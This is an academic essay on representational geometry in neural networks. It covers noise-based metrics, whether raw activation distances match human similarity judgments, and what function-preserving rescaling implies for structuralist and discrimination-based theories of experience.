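Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that the Euclidean distance between average responses ranks pairs of stimuli by how easy they are to tell apart if the noise is Gaussian, has the same size in every direction and doesn't depend on the stimulus. If the noise is larger in some directions, we need the Mahalanobis distance with the noise covariance instead. This is the earlier formula with the covariance across repetitions of a single input in place of the covariance across inputs.

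For the activations p = (1, 1), q = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first unit and 1/2 in the second. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the distance from p to q is 2 and the distance from p to r is 1. An ideal observer who sees one noisy response and has to choose between two equally likely stimuli would be right 84% of the time for p and q, and 69% for p and r. If we stretch the noisy activations by diag(4, 1/2), the difference between p and q becomes 1/2 and the difference between p and r becomes 4. The standard deviations become 4 in the first unit and 1/4 in the second, so the distances are still 2 and 1.

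The same holds for every invertible linear change, for the same reason as with the data covariance. Invertible nonlinear maps also leave the observer's accuracy unchanged, since the observer could undo the map first.

Correlations in the noise matter too. *Representational geometry & noise*, a teaching example for neuroscientists by Guo and Schütt, simulates two neurons whose noise has a correlation of 0.7. Two stimuli are the same Euclidean distance from a third, but one lies in the direction in which the noise varies most. In this simulation, an ideal observer would tell that one from the third stimulus 74% of the time and the other 88% of the time.

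The noise might also have a fixed size that doesn't change when we rescale the units, as in a chip that adds the same amount of independent electrical noise to every unit. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the readout is (1, 1), the output noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. After we stretch the activations by diag(4, 1/2) and change the readout to (1/4, 2), the chip still adds 0.1 to each unit, but the output noise rises to 0.20. The stretched network therefore behaves differently from the original. In this case, noise fixes the distances by ruling out the changes that would alter them.

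A noisy layer therefore comes closer than anything else so far to fixing a distance between its own activations. The distance stays the same under function-preserving changes and doesn't depend on a choice of inputs, and the noise limits what later layers can do. The distance is also unique under Kriegeskorte and Wei's assumptions, since the best possible decoder's accuracy, a linear decoder's accuracy and the information that the response carries about the stimulus all put pairs in the same order.

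Those assumptions often fail because the noise in real neurons tends to grow with their activity. If each neuron varies independently according to a Poisson distribution, with variance equal to its average rate, we can take the square root of the responses before measuring distance. The difference between 4 and 9 spikes is then about the same as the difference between 100 and 121, because the square roots differ by 1 in both cases. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the general problem, in which noise depends on the stimulus and doesn't follow a bell curve, as unresolved.

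They also show that how well a layer separates neighboring stimuli doesn't determine how well it separates stimuli that are further apart. In a simulation with two neurons, 30 stimuli lie along a line. Bending the line into a fold leaves every stimulus as easy to tell from its neighbors as before, but makes stimuli on opposite sides of the fold easy to confuse.

### Networks without noise

Most artificial networks have no noise in their hidden layers when in use. The same input gives the same activation every time, so the noise covariance is zero and has no inverse. An ideal observer could tell any two different activations apart perfectly, however close they are, so discriminability can't be used to judge which inputs are more alike.

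Some networks do have noise in their activations during training. Variational autoencoders add it to their latent variables, and some training methods set random units to zero, but developers usually turn this off afterwards. Low-precision arithmetic causes rounding errors, but a computer repeats them exactly for the same input. Weights are noisy only if the hardware or the training adds noise to them.

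An analyst can add noise to a network to see which activations become hard to distinguish, but the analyst then chooses the noise covariance. Adding the same amount of noise to every unit gives Euclidean distances for whichever version of the network the analyst has, so it is the same choice as adding an identity matrix.

An ordinary language model is random only when it draws the next token from its output probabilities. This randomness defines the Fisher–Rao distance between outputs, and carrying that distance back to the hidden layers gives the pullback metric again.

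## Why do raw activation distances often predict human similarity judgments?

Nothing examined so far fixes a single distance in most hidden layers. Yet plain Euclidean distances or cosine similarities between raw activations often agree with human similarity judgments. Anyone who thinks the choice of metric is arbitrary has to explain this agreement.

### Judging distorted images

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 judgments about small image patches. For each judgment, a person saw a patch and two altered copies, such as one blurred and one noisy, and chose the copy that looked closer to the original.

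To get a network's answer, they ran the three patches through it and recorded the activations in several layers. At each position in the image, they rescaled the activations to unit length and took the squared Euclidean distance between the original and each copy. They then averaged over positions and summed over layers. This amounts to using cosine similarity, and no part of it was fitted to human judgments. The network's score on each judgment is the share of people who made the same choice it did, so guessing scores 50% on average.

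| Distance | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between pixels | 63.2% |
| Network with random weights | 64.3% |
| Four networks trained without labels | 67.2% to 68.4% |
| Three image classifiers | 67.0% to 68.9% |
| The same classifiers with learned channel weights | 69.2% to 70.0% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

Training matters, since a network with random weights predicts human similarity judgments barely better than the pixels do. But the kind of training matters little here, because networks trained without class labels did about as well as the classifiers.

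Zhang and colleagues kept each classifier fixed and fitted one weight per channel to the human judgments. This raised the average score by only 0.9 to 2.2 points, even though about half of the channel weights for one classifier, AlexNet, came out as zero. A distance that ignores half of the channels therefore agrees with people about as well as one that counts them all equally. All three classifiers use ReLU, so an engineer could rescale their channels without changing any classification. Moderate rescaling may barely change the score, but that would be because the test is not very sensitive to the weights, not because the network fixes them.

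Zhang and colleagues concluded that features good for classification are also good for predicting perceived similarity. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether such distances need deep networks and builds one from linear prediction. It also cites work after Zhang and colleagues' in which better classifiers sometimes gave worse perceptual distances.

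### Picking the odd one out

Distorted copies of one patch test a narrow kind of similarity. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared networks with people on images of 1,854 kinds of object. They used 1.46 million responses from 5,301 people. For each response, a person saw three images, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and picked the one least like the others. People often disagree about harder triplets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. Repeated answers to 1,000 of the triplets showed that no method could match more than about 67% of the responses. Guessing would match 33%.

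For each network, Muttenthaler and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the activations for each pair of images in a triplet and took the image outside the most similar pair as the network's answer. They then repeated the test after multiplying the activations by a matrix fitted to the human responses.

| Network | Raw cosine | After the learned transformation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an early image classifier | 50.5% | 53.8% |
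| ResNet-50 classifier | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained without labels (SimCLR) | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on images and captions | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14, trained on about three billion labeled images | 53.9% | 61.2% |

All the raw scores are well above chance, but they are a poor guide to how much a network has learned about objects. Across the networks tested, they had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test. AlexNet's raw cosines match human judgments more often than CLIP ViT-L/14's, even though AlexNet classifies 57% of ImageNet images correctly and CLIP ViT-L/14 classifies 84%.

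CLIP's training compares images with captions by the cosine between their unit-length embeddings, which leaves little freedom to stretch the final embeddings. AlexNet's hidden units can be rescaled freely. CLIP therefore has the better claim to fix its cosines, but they match human judgments less well than AlexNet's do. This is only one pair of networks, and another version of CLIP scored 52.8%, but it shows that whether a network fixes its cosines is a separate question from how well they match human judgments.

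How well activation distances predict human judgments also depends on the layer. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the final layers best match odd-one-out judgments, while intermediate layers of small networks best match judgments about distorted images. Because no layer is best for both, the analyst has to know which kind of similarity to measure before choosing a layer.

### What the learned transformation shows

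Multiplying the activations by a fitted matrix W amounts to choosing the metric matrix G = WᵀW, in this case from human data.

Suppose the activations p = (1, 1), q = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1) from earlier belong to a cat, a lion and a sofa. The first unit responds to animals and the second to things found in a house. The cat has the same cosine, 0.71, with the lion and with the sofa, so the lion and the sofa tie as the odd one out under the raw metric. If W doubles the first unit, the cat's cosine with the lion rises to 0.89 and its cosine with the sofa falls to 0.45, which makes the sofa the odd one out. If W doubles the second unit instead, the lion is the odd one out.

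To estimate the probability that a person pairs two of the three images, Muttenthaler and colleagues take the exponential of that pair's inner product and divide it by the sum of the exponentials for all three pairs. In the example, the inner products are 1 for cat and lion, 1 for cat and sofa, and 0 for lion and sofa, so the probability of pairing the cat with the lion is 0.42. Doubling the first unit changes the inner products to 4, 1 and 0 and raises this probability to 0.94. They choose the W that makes the actual responses most probable, with a penalty on large entries.

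They tested W only on objects left out of the fitting, so the gains don't come from memorizing particular images. The same W also improved agreement with two other datasets, in which people placed similar images close together on a screen.

A matrix can only reweight and combine information that is already in an activation. The gain for CLIP, from 46.7% to 60.6%, therefore shows that its activations already distinguished objects in many of the ways people do, but the raw cosine weighted those distinctions differently. The remaining gap might come from information that the activations lack or that only a nonlinear map could extract. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test nonlinear maps.

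The gain doesn't show that the network itself weights the distinctions this way, because G comes from people's responses. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes the procedure as a transformation from the network's space into the human similarity space. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) fits a similar transformation that also carries over how uncertain people were about each choice.

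Human judgments don't determine a single G. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) used a larger set of 4.7 million responses to fit two kinds of transformation. The naive one penalizes only large entries in W, while gLocal also penalizes changes to which images are close to each other in the original space. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the naive transformation matched 60.13% of the held-out responses and gLocal matched 60.05%.

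But the two metrics disagree about which images are most alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the nearest neighbor of each of 50,000 ImageNet images before and after each transformation. The gLocal transformation kept the same nearest neighbor for 76.3% of images, and the naive one for only 12.2%. We can't use the odd-one-out data to choose between the metrics, because the three images in a triplet are chosen at random and usually come from different categories. The responses therefore give a lot of information about whether a dog is more like a cat than like a candelabra, but very little about which two dogs are most alike.

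When a simple classifier had to learn new categories from five examples each, it averaged 67.7% accuracy with the original activations, 47.6% after the naive transformation and 69.9% after gLocal. A metric that agrees much better with human judgments can therefore be much worse for learning new categories.

### Regularities of training or a fortunate default

Raw activation distances may predict human similarity judgments because training shapes the activations so that ordinary distances reflect how similar the images are. Alternatively, the identity matrix may just be a reasonable default metric, and many other metrics might agree with people about as well.

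The training objective alone doesn't support the first explanation. The example with cats, dogs, cars and trucks showed that a classifier can arrange its classes in different ways with almost the same loss. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that in contrastive training, once a group of images is far from all the others, moving it somewhere else equally far away hardly changes the loss.

Networks still group related classes together to some extent. If training causes this, something other than the objective must be responsible, such as the visual resemblance between related classes or the starting weights and optimizers that also make separate training runs converge. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that contrastive networks might get their overall arrangement from their random starting weights.

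Obvious triplets best illustrate the idea of a fortunate default. If a candelabra is five times as far from a cat as a dog is, an invertible linear change to the activations can make the dog farther away only if it stretches some direction at least five times as much as another. So if a network separates broad categories widely, all but the most extreme metrics will give the same answer on such triplets. This fits the finding that CLIP and other networks trained on images and captions made almost no errors with raw cosines on triplets where people's answers were very consistent. It also fits the small effect of the learned channel weights in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

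But human-like similarities are easier to fit to the activations than at least one alternative. As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted gLocal transformations to false responses, in which the odd one out was always an object the person had not chosen. These transformations either left the activations unchanged or made them substantially worse for other tasks.

Some evidence shows that training affects how much weight the raw metric gives to different distinctions. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared ResNet-50 classifiers trained with different objectives. One trained with a cosine-based objective had 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 52.8% raw agreement with people. Another, trained with label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, had 77.6% and 45.8%. The training objective can therefore change raw agreement by seven points with almost no change in accuracy. A third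 classifier, trained with a penalty on large output scores, agreed with people 5.1 points less often than the cosine version, but only 2.5 points less after the learned transformation. About half of the original gap may therefore have come from the weights, and the rest from what the activations contained. The comparison isn't exact, because each raw figure comes from whichever of two layers scored higher.

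The classifiers also provide evidence against the identity matrix as the best choice. For networks trained with the ordinary classification objective, raw cosines between the output scores agreed with people better than raw cosines between the last hidden activations. The output scores are Uh + b, where h is the hidden activation, U the readout weights and b a list of constants. The Euclidean distance between two images' scores is therefore the distance between their hidden activations under the metric matrix UᵀU. (The constants cancel in distances but can affect cosines.)

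Unlike the identity, this matrix comes from the network, so function-preserving changes to the hidden units don't alter the distances it gives. It is closely related to the causal inner product, since it sums the squared score changes over all classes and weights every class equally. It isn't unique, because adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the matrix but not the probabilities. In networks trained with other objectives, the hidden layer often agreed better with people. Still, a metric that depends on the readout sometimes predicts human judgments better than the default.

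One could test the two explanations directly by making many copies of one trained ReLU classifier, randomly rescaling the hidden units in each and adjusting the weights to compensate. All the copies would give the same outputs, so any difference in their odd-one-out scores would come from the metric. If training had found a particularly good weighting, the original should score higher than nearly all the copies, and scores should fall steadily as the rescaling gets stronger. If moderately rescaled copies often scored as well or better, the original weighting would not be special. Trying other fixed metrics on the original network, such as the sum of absolute differences, would also help. The studies described here mostly compare different networks, which differ in the information they represent as well as in how they weight it.

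### High scores without the same computation

Similarity scores can also be high when two systems work differently. Suppose one system responds only to an object's length and another only to its brightness. We show both systems four images with lengths 1, 2, 5 and 6 and matching brightnesses. The distances between the images are the same in both systems, so representational similarity analysis gives a perfect score of 1. If the brightnesses are 1, 5, 2 and 6 instead, the rank correlation between the two tables of distances falls to −0.09. The systems are the same as before, but length and brightness no longer match across the images.

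This matters for claims that networks see as brains do. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that two systems that classify objects can easily get high similarity scores. The paper notes that image classifiers fail to account for the results of most vision experiments in psychology, even though researchers often take their high scores as a sign that they model biological vision well.

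Even without confounded images, a few strong features can dominate the score. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared many pairs of small networks trained on various tasks. Ideally, networks trained on the same two tasks would have the highest scores, but according to the paper, the scores can mislead when some features affect the activations more than others. In a simulation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), the score soon stopped rising because correlations irrelevant to the task outweighed the relevant ones.

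The choice of measure can also affect what we conclude about how a network works. Grujičić argues that different similarity measures match different network mechanisms with brain mechanisms, so a high score under one measure doesn't establish that the network explains how the brain recognizes objects.

Scores can also change when behavior hardly does. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found that in many cases they could easily modify a network's representations to change its centered kernel alignment (CKA) score without substantially changing what the network did. Their modifications don't all have to preserve the function exactly, so this result is looser than those from the rescaling tests described earlier, but it covers the measure that did best at matching layers across training runs.

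Raw distances can also make aligned networks look different. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), two networks can be exactly aligned, as the paper defines it, and still get a low raw CKA score because one of them scales its features unequally, duplicates some of them or contains redundant ones. The paper proves that exact alignment guarantees a perfect score once these differences are removed, but the score is then no longer a comparison of raw distances.

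## What does this mean for theories that tie experience to similarity inside a system?

The look of orange is hard to describe by itself, but we can easily say that orange is more like red than like blue. A quality space records such comparisons by placing similar qualities close together. Several theories use quality spaces to explain what experiences are like, but they disagree about where the similarities come from. If the similarities come from distances between a system's internal states, those distances have to be facts about the system, but in most hidden layers the raw distances depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. The arguments below concern what each theory would imply about a machine that had experiences. They give no reason to think that any current machine does.

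### Placing qualities by what a creature can tell apart

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how stimuli relate to perception, build quality spaces from judgments of similarity. They ask people, for example, whether purple or orange is more like blue, and an algorithm places the colors so that the distances fit the answers. For hues the result is a ring, although the wavelengths of light lie on a line. The philosopher Austen Clark (1993) argues that this method could explain how things look and feel without taking looks and feels for granted. In *A Theory of Sentience* (2000), he describes orange by its relations, as a reddish yellow that is equally similar to red and to yellow.

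Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, objects to using people's judgments about their own experiences because nobody else can check those judgments. He instead uses just noticeable differences between stimuli. Two color patches are just noticeably different for someone who can tell them apart but couldn't if they were physically any closer. An experimenter starts with one patch and works outward in these steps until the stimuli become imperceptible. People can tell two patches apart only if the patches produce different mental qualities, so a map of the patches is also a map of the qualities.

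According to Rosenthal, the number of just-noticeable steps between two qualities is the only measure of how similar they are. Suppose someone can just tell two lights apart when one is 10% brighter. Lights of 10 and 12.1 units are two steps apart (10 to 11, then 11 to 12.1). Lights of 100 and 121 units are also two steps apart, although the physical difference is ten times as large. The calculation doesn't use distances between brain states.

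### Looking for the same similarities in the brain

Other theorists expect the quality space to reappear in the brain, a view called neural structuralism. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, assume that an experience is defined, at least for scientific purposes, by its place among all the others, and that neural states mirror the similarities among experiences. Under these assumptions, a brain area can be the basis of color experience only if its activity shares the structure of color space.

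They apply this rule to an experiment by Brouwer and Heeger, who showed people eight colors spaced evenly around a ring and recorded their brain activity with functional MRI. In the visual area V4, the activity patterns also formed a ring, with the pattern for red closer to the one for orange than to the one for green. In the earlier area V1, the patterns didn't form a ring, although the colors were easier to decode from V1. Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is currently the best candidate. They call the constraint comparative because V4 doesn't match the color space perfectly.

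Neural structuralists differ on how much structure has to match. In *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, Lyre proposes a structure-preserving mapping from the brain's self-organized maps onto quality spaces. Fink and colleagues take no position on whether the shared structure includes distances. In *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, Kob (2023) quotes a stronger claim from this literature, that "conscious content is defined by neuronal pattern-similarity distances." The problem with raw distances applies to this stronger claim when it is extended to machines.

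### What an equivalent network would imply

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Euclidean distances between a machine's activations in some layer determine how similar its qualities are.
2. A function-preserving change can alter which of two inputs is nearer to a third in that layer.
3. Such a change leaves the output for every input the same, including any answer the machine gives about similarity.
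4. The change would therefore alter the machine's qualities without altering any of its responses.

The second premise is true of a ReLU layer, for example, and the third is true by definition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up the first premise or limit it to certain layers.

Suppose the activations from the earlier example represent three colors, with (1, 1) for purple, (1, 0) for blue and (0, 1) for red. A later stage compares two colors by taking the difference on each unit, multiplying it by a weight of 1, squaring the results and adding them. The result is 1 for purple and blue and 1 for purple and red. We now apply the same stretch as before, diag(4, 1/2), and change the two weights to 1/4 and 2. Both results are still 1, but by raw distance purple is now eight times as far from red as from blue. If raw distances determined the qualities of the machine's experience,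 its purple would now be much more like its blue than its red, although its output still rates purple as equally similar to both.

This is strange but not contradictory. To make it an objection, we need a further premise that links experience to reports. Paßler and Doerig (2024) supply one in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*. Researchers can measure the structure of experience only through reports and other behavior. If neural structure mirrors the structure of experience, it must also shape those reports in a way that preserves the structure, or we could learn nothing about experience from them. Paßler and Doerig use this premise to rule out the physical layout of neurons as the relevant structure, because moving a neuron while keeping all its connections would change the layout without changing any response.

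### Accepting the change

A defender of raw distances could accept that qualities may change undetectably. In *How to think about mental qualities*, Rosenthal describes a common version of this idea, that one person's qualities could be inverted relative to another's with no outward sign. But the usual inversion swaps the qualities and keeps the relations among them, whereas rescaling changes those relations.

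This is harder for structuralists to accept, because they hold that each quality depends on its relations to all the others. If we multiply only the first unit by 4 in the example, red stays at (0, 1), but its distance from purple grows from 1 to 4. On their view, the quality of red would change even though the machine's activation for red and its response to red stay the same.

A similar dispute surrounds integrated information theory, which identifies experience with the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts. Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog (2019) criticize it with the unfolding argument. A network with feedback loops that runs for a fixed number of steps can be replaced by one without loops that gives the same outputs. For example, a single unit needs a loop to keep a running total of three inputs, but a chain of three units that each add one input gives the same total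 without a loop. According to integrated information theory, the network with loops can have experiences and the one without can't. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or untestable, because the two networks respond identically.

In a published reply, Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun object to the behaviorist or functionalist assumption that what a system does determines what it experiences. Paßler and Doerig quote them as saying that each of us knows the link between experience and reports first-hand, and that this link motivates both the measurements and the theories. On this view, researchers can develop a theory in people, where the link holds, and then apply it to systems where it may not. Supporters of integrated information theory also argue that explaining what a system does leaves out something about experience. *Of maps and grids* describes two systems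 that can both move the eyes to a bright dot, and argues that explaining how they do it doesn't explain why we experience the dot at a place in an extended visual field. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, reject the assumption that science can account only for objective properties. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answer that private experience can neither support nor refute a theory, because scientists can refer to it only through reports.

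This reply works better for causal structure than for raw distances. Unfolding changes which parts of a system affect which others, so we could use a theory tested on people to tell whether a machine has the relevant kind of loop. A theory based on raw distances would need to specify a scale for each of a machine's units, and experiments on people's brains can't determine those scales. Integrated information theory may not face the rescaling problem, because doubling a unit's activity and halving its outgoing weights changes the numbers assigned to its states but not its effects on other units.

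Accepting that experience could change undetectably also weakens the evidence for neural structuralism. The match between V4 and color space supports the theory only because people's judgments are evidence of what color space is like. If similarities among experiences could change without those judgments changing, the match would be much weaker evidence that V4 has the right structure.

### Restricting the equivalent networks

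A structuralist could also place qualities only in the parts of a network where the allowed changes preserve similarity comparisons. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer, for example, these changes never affect which of two inputs is nearer to a third, so the theory would have definite implications about that stream.

But the same model may have other layers where raw distances are arbitrary, and a theory shouldn't place experience in the residual stream just because distances are less arbitrary there. Whether a layer's distances are arbitrary also depends on details that seem irrelevant to experience, such as whether the network uses ReLU or GELU. Two networks with very similar activations and outputs could then differ in whether the similarities among the qualities of their experiences were well defined.

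This reply is more plausible for brains. Neurons can't fire at negative rates or above a maximum, and noise limits how much information they can pass to later neurons, so multiplying one neuron's firing rate by 4 and weakening its synapses might change behavior. The rescaling argument is therefore weaker against neural structuralism about brains than about ordinary digital networks.

### Using a structure that survives

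Fink and colleagues don't require distances, so they could rely on a weaker structure that all the allowed changes preserve, such as the order of the hues around a closed loop of activations.

However, the usual way of finding the loop can fail after such changes. Suppose eight colors lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the first two units, while a third unit alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 from one color to the next. Neighboring colors are 0.79 apart, and colors two steps apart are 1.41 apart. If a function-preserving change multiplies the third unit by 20, neighbors become 4.07 apart, while colors two steps apart stay 1.41 apart. Brouwer and Heeger looked for the loop with principal component analysis. In this example, a plot of the two largest components would show a loop before the change and two separate groups of four colors after it. Kob also warns that the analyst chooses how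 many dimensions to keep, and that the brain may not operate on those dimensions.

A loop also has much less structure than a color space. Fink and colleagues expect their constraint to rule out most brain areas because color space is complex and asymmetrical. They concede that if psychophysics captured only how many experiences a person can distinguish, any area of the brain might match. The more structure we discard to find what stays the same under every change of weights, the closer we get to that situation. Distances based on outputs or on a layer's own noise keep more structure, but they measure how a difference between activations affects the output or how detectable it is, not raw neural similarity.

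### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a general version of this problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world, not the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it, because any set with enough members has any structure if we may choose the relations freely.

Any eight different activations from a layer, even in a network with random weights, can be assigned to eight hues in any order. If two activations count as neighbors when their hues are next to each other on the color wheel, the activations form a ring. If a brain area only needed some relation with the structure of the hue circle to match color experience, V1 would qualify as easily as V4. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* says that the structure of experience maps to a subset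 of neural structures, so the theory has to specify which subset.

Fink and colleagues avoid triviality by specifying the relation as similarity between activation patterns. In a machine, if we leave the relation open, nearly every layer meets the theory's condition, but if we choose raw distance, the result depends on arbitrary weights. A structuralist therefore needs a specific relation that doesn't depend on arbitrary weights.

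Lyre looks to space and time for a distance between a system's internal states. This may suit brains, where the timing of signals can affect what happens next. The approach offers little for a network running on an ordinary computer, which could store a layer's numbers in a different order in memory and still calculate the same result.

### Relations that the system uses

The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes a different restriction. A relation among internal states counts only if it makes a systematic difference to later processing, and it must also be a relation that the system actually uses. Paßler and Doerig turn this idea into four criteria for neural structures that could mirror experience:

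- Sensitivity: changing the structure must change later processing.
- Organization: small changes must have small effects and large changes large ones.
- Exploitation: later processes must use the relations themselves.
- Contextualization: what the structure represents depends on the processing around it.

Exploitation is the hardest requirement for activations to meet. Shea's example of a system that fails it is the honeybee dance, in which more wiggles mean that the nectar is farther away. Similar dances stand for similar distances, but bees don't use these relations between dances. They respond to each dance separately and don't compare dances to work out how far apart two sources are.

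Later processing can also discard similarities that an observer finds in a layer. Suppose a layer has units for red, orange and blue, and its activations are (1, 0.8, 0) for a red patch, (0.8, 1, 0) for an orange one and (0, 0, 1) for a blue one. Red is 0.28 from orange and 1.62 from blue. If the next stage keeps only the strongest unit and sets the others to 0, every pair of patches is 1.41 apart. Paßler and Doerig note that researchers have proposed this kind of readout for color processing in the brain, which would count against V4 even though its activity patterns form a ring.

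These criteria pick out a definite distance in the earlier example with purple, blue and red. The comparison stage's weights define a metric that changes along with the activations when they are rescaled, so purple stays at distance 1 from both blue and red. This metric passes all three tests for a privileged metric because rescaling doesn't change its distances, the stage's arithmetic determines it, and the machine's reports depend on it. But another stage that compared colors with different weights would use a different metric on the same layer.

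But many networks have no such stage. An image classifier that handles one picture at a time resembles the bees, because no step compares one picture's activation with another's. When someone asks a language model whether purple is more like blue or red, its activations for all three words are available at once, so later layers could compare them. But the model might instead answer from regularities in its training text, without using a distance between those activations. To find out, researchers could move one color's activation in small steps and check whether the answers change as a particular metric predicts.

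### Comparing spaces across brains and networks

The philosopher Paul Churchland used activation spaces to explain meaning as well as sensation. In his state-space semantics, a concept's content depends on its position in a network's activation space, and concepts with nearby positions have similar meanings. Fink and colleagues cite his work on color, which maps the standard color solid onto the activity of model cells that signal opposing pairs of colors.

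Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that treating concepts as positions in a neural space doesn't explain how two people can share a concept. Brains differ in how many neurons they have and in what those neurons respond to, so a position in one brain's space doesn't pick out a position in another's. We could match dimensions that represent the same property, such as redness, but then we would be assuming the contents the theory is supposed to explain.

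Laakso and Cottrell (2000) answered the first part of this objection by comparing distances instead of positions. They trained networks to classify colors, varying the color encoding and the number of hidden units. They correlated the distances between hidden activations across networks and found that the networks had reached similar arrangements. This method can compare networks with different numbers of hidden units because it uses only the distances within each network.

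A network can fail this test against a rescaled copy of itself. In the example, the three distances before and after the rescaling have a correlation of only 0.51, even though the two networks respond identically. This is an extreme case because it uses only three colors and a strong stretch, and the random rescaling of large image classifiers described earlier had a much smaller effect. Laakso and Cottrell's result is therefore good evidence that training on the same task leads to similar arrangements. It doesn't show that raw distances constitute the content, because if they did, two networks could differ in content while responding identically.

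Even identical distances don't determine what the dimensions mean. Paßler and Doerig compare a two-dimensional space for color (red–green and yellow–blue) with one for emotion (pleasant–unpleasant and calm–aroused). The points could have the same arrangement in both spaces, and only the connections to the rest of the brain determine which space represents color and which represents emotion. Appealing to these connections answers the second part of Fodor and Lepore's objection, but it makes content depend on the whole system instead of on the geometry of one layer.

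Fink and colleagues think that differences between individuals are less of a problem for experience than for meaning. They expect experiences to vary because nervous systems do, and they predict that people with red–green color blindness experience every color differently from other people. But people with this condition also differ from others in which colors they can tell apart, whereas a network and its rescaled copy distinguish exactly the same inputs.

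### Defining the space by discrimination

The rescaling argument doesn't apply to Rosenthal's quality spaces. A function-preserving change leaves every response the same, so the machine still distinguishes exactly the same stimuli, and the number of steps between any two of them doesn't change. The theory also needs no privileged metric for a hidden layer.

Applying Rosenthal's theory to a machine raises other difficulties, starting with what counts as telling two stimuli apart. A network without noise gives slightly different output scores for almost any two inputs, so if any difference counts, there are no just noticeable differences. If the machine instead has to answer "same" or "different" by sampling from its output probabilities, the result depends on the temperature the operator sets. Suppose the score for "different" is 0.55 higher than the score for "same". The machine answers "different"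 63% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 75% of the time at 0.5. If the threshold for telling them apart is 75%, the operator can make the pair discriminable just by lowering the temperature. Rosenthal accepts that a person's abilities vary from one moment to the next, so he might also accept that a machine's abilities vary with its temperature.

Counting steps may also give the wrong similarities between distant stimuli. In Kriegeskorte and Wei's simulation of a folded line, two stimuli on opposite sides of the fold could be many steps apart along the line but only a little above the threshold when compared directly. Rosenthal's count would make them very different even though direct comparison would make them similar.

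Byrne argues in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities* that there are no mental qualities of the kind Rosenthal describes. Rosenthal infers these qualities from which stimuli a creature can tell apart, so if Byrne is right, a map of those abilities is only a map of stimuli.

Rosenthal's theory doesn't imply that a machine with a quality space is conscious. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, he argues that mental qualities can occur without being conscious, and that perceptual discrimination, not consciousness, explains what they are. People forced to guess about stimuli they report not seeing can do better than chance. A complete map of what a network can tell apart would therefore leave open whether the network experiences anything.
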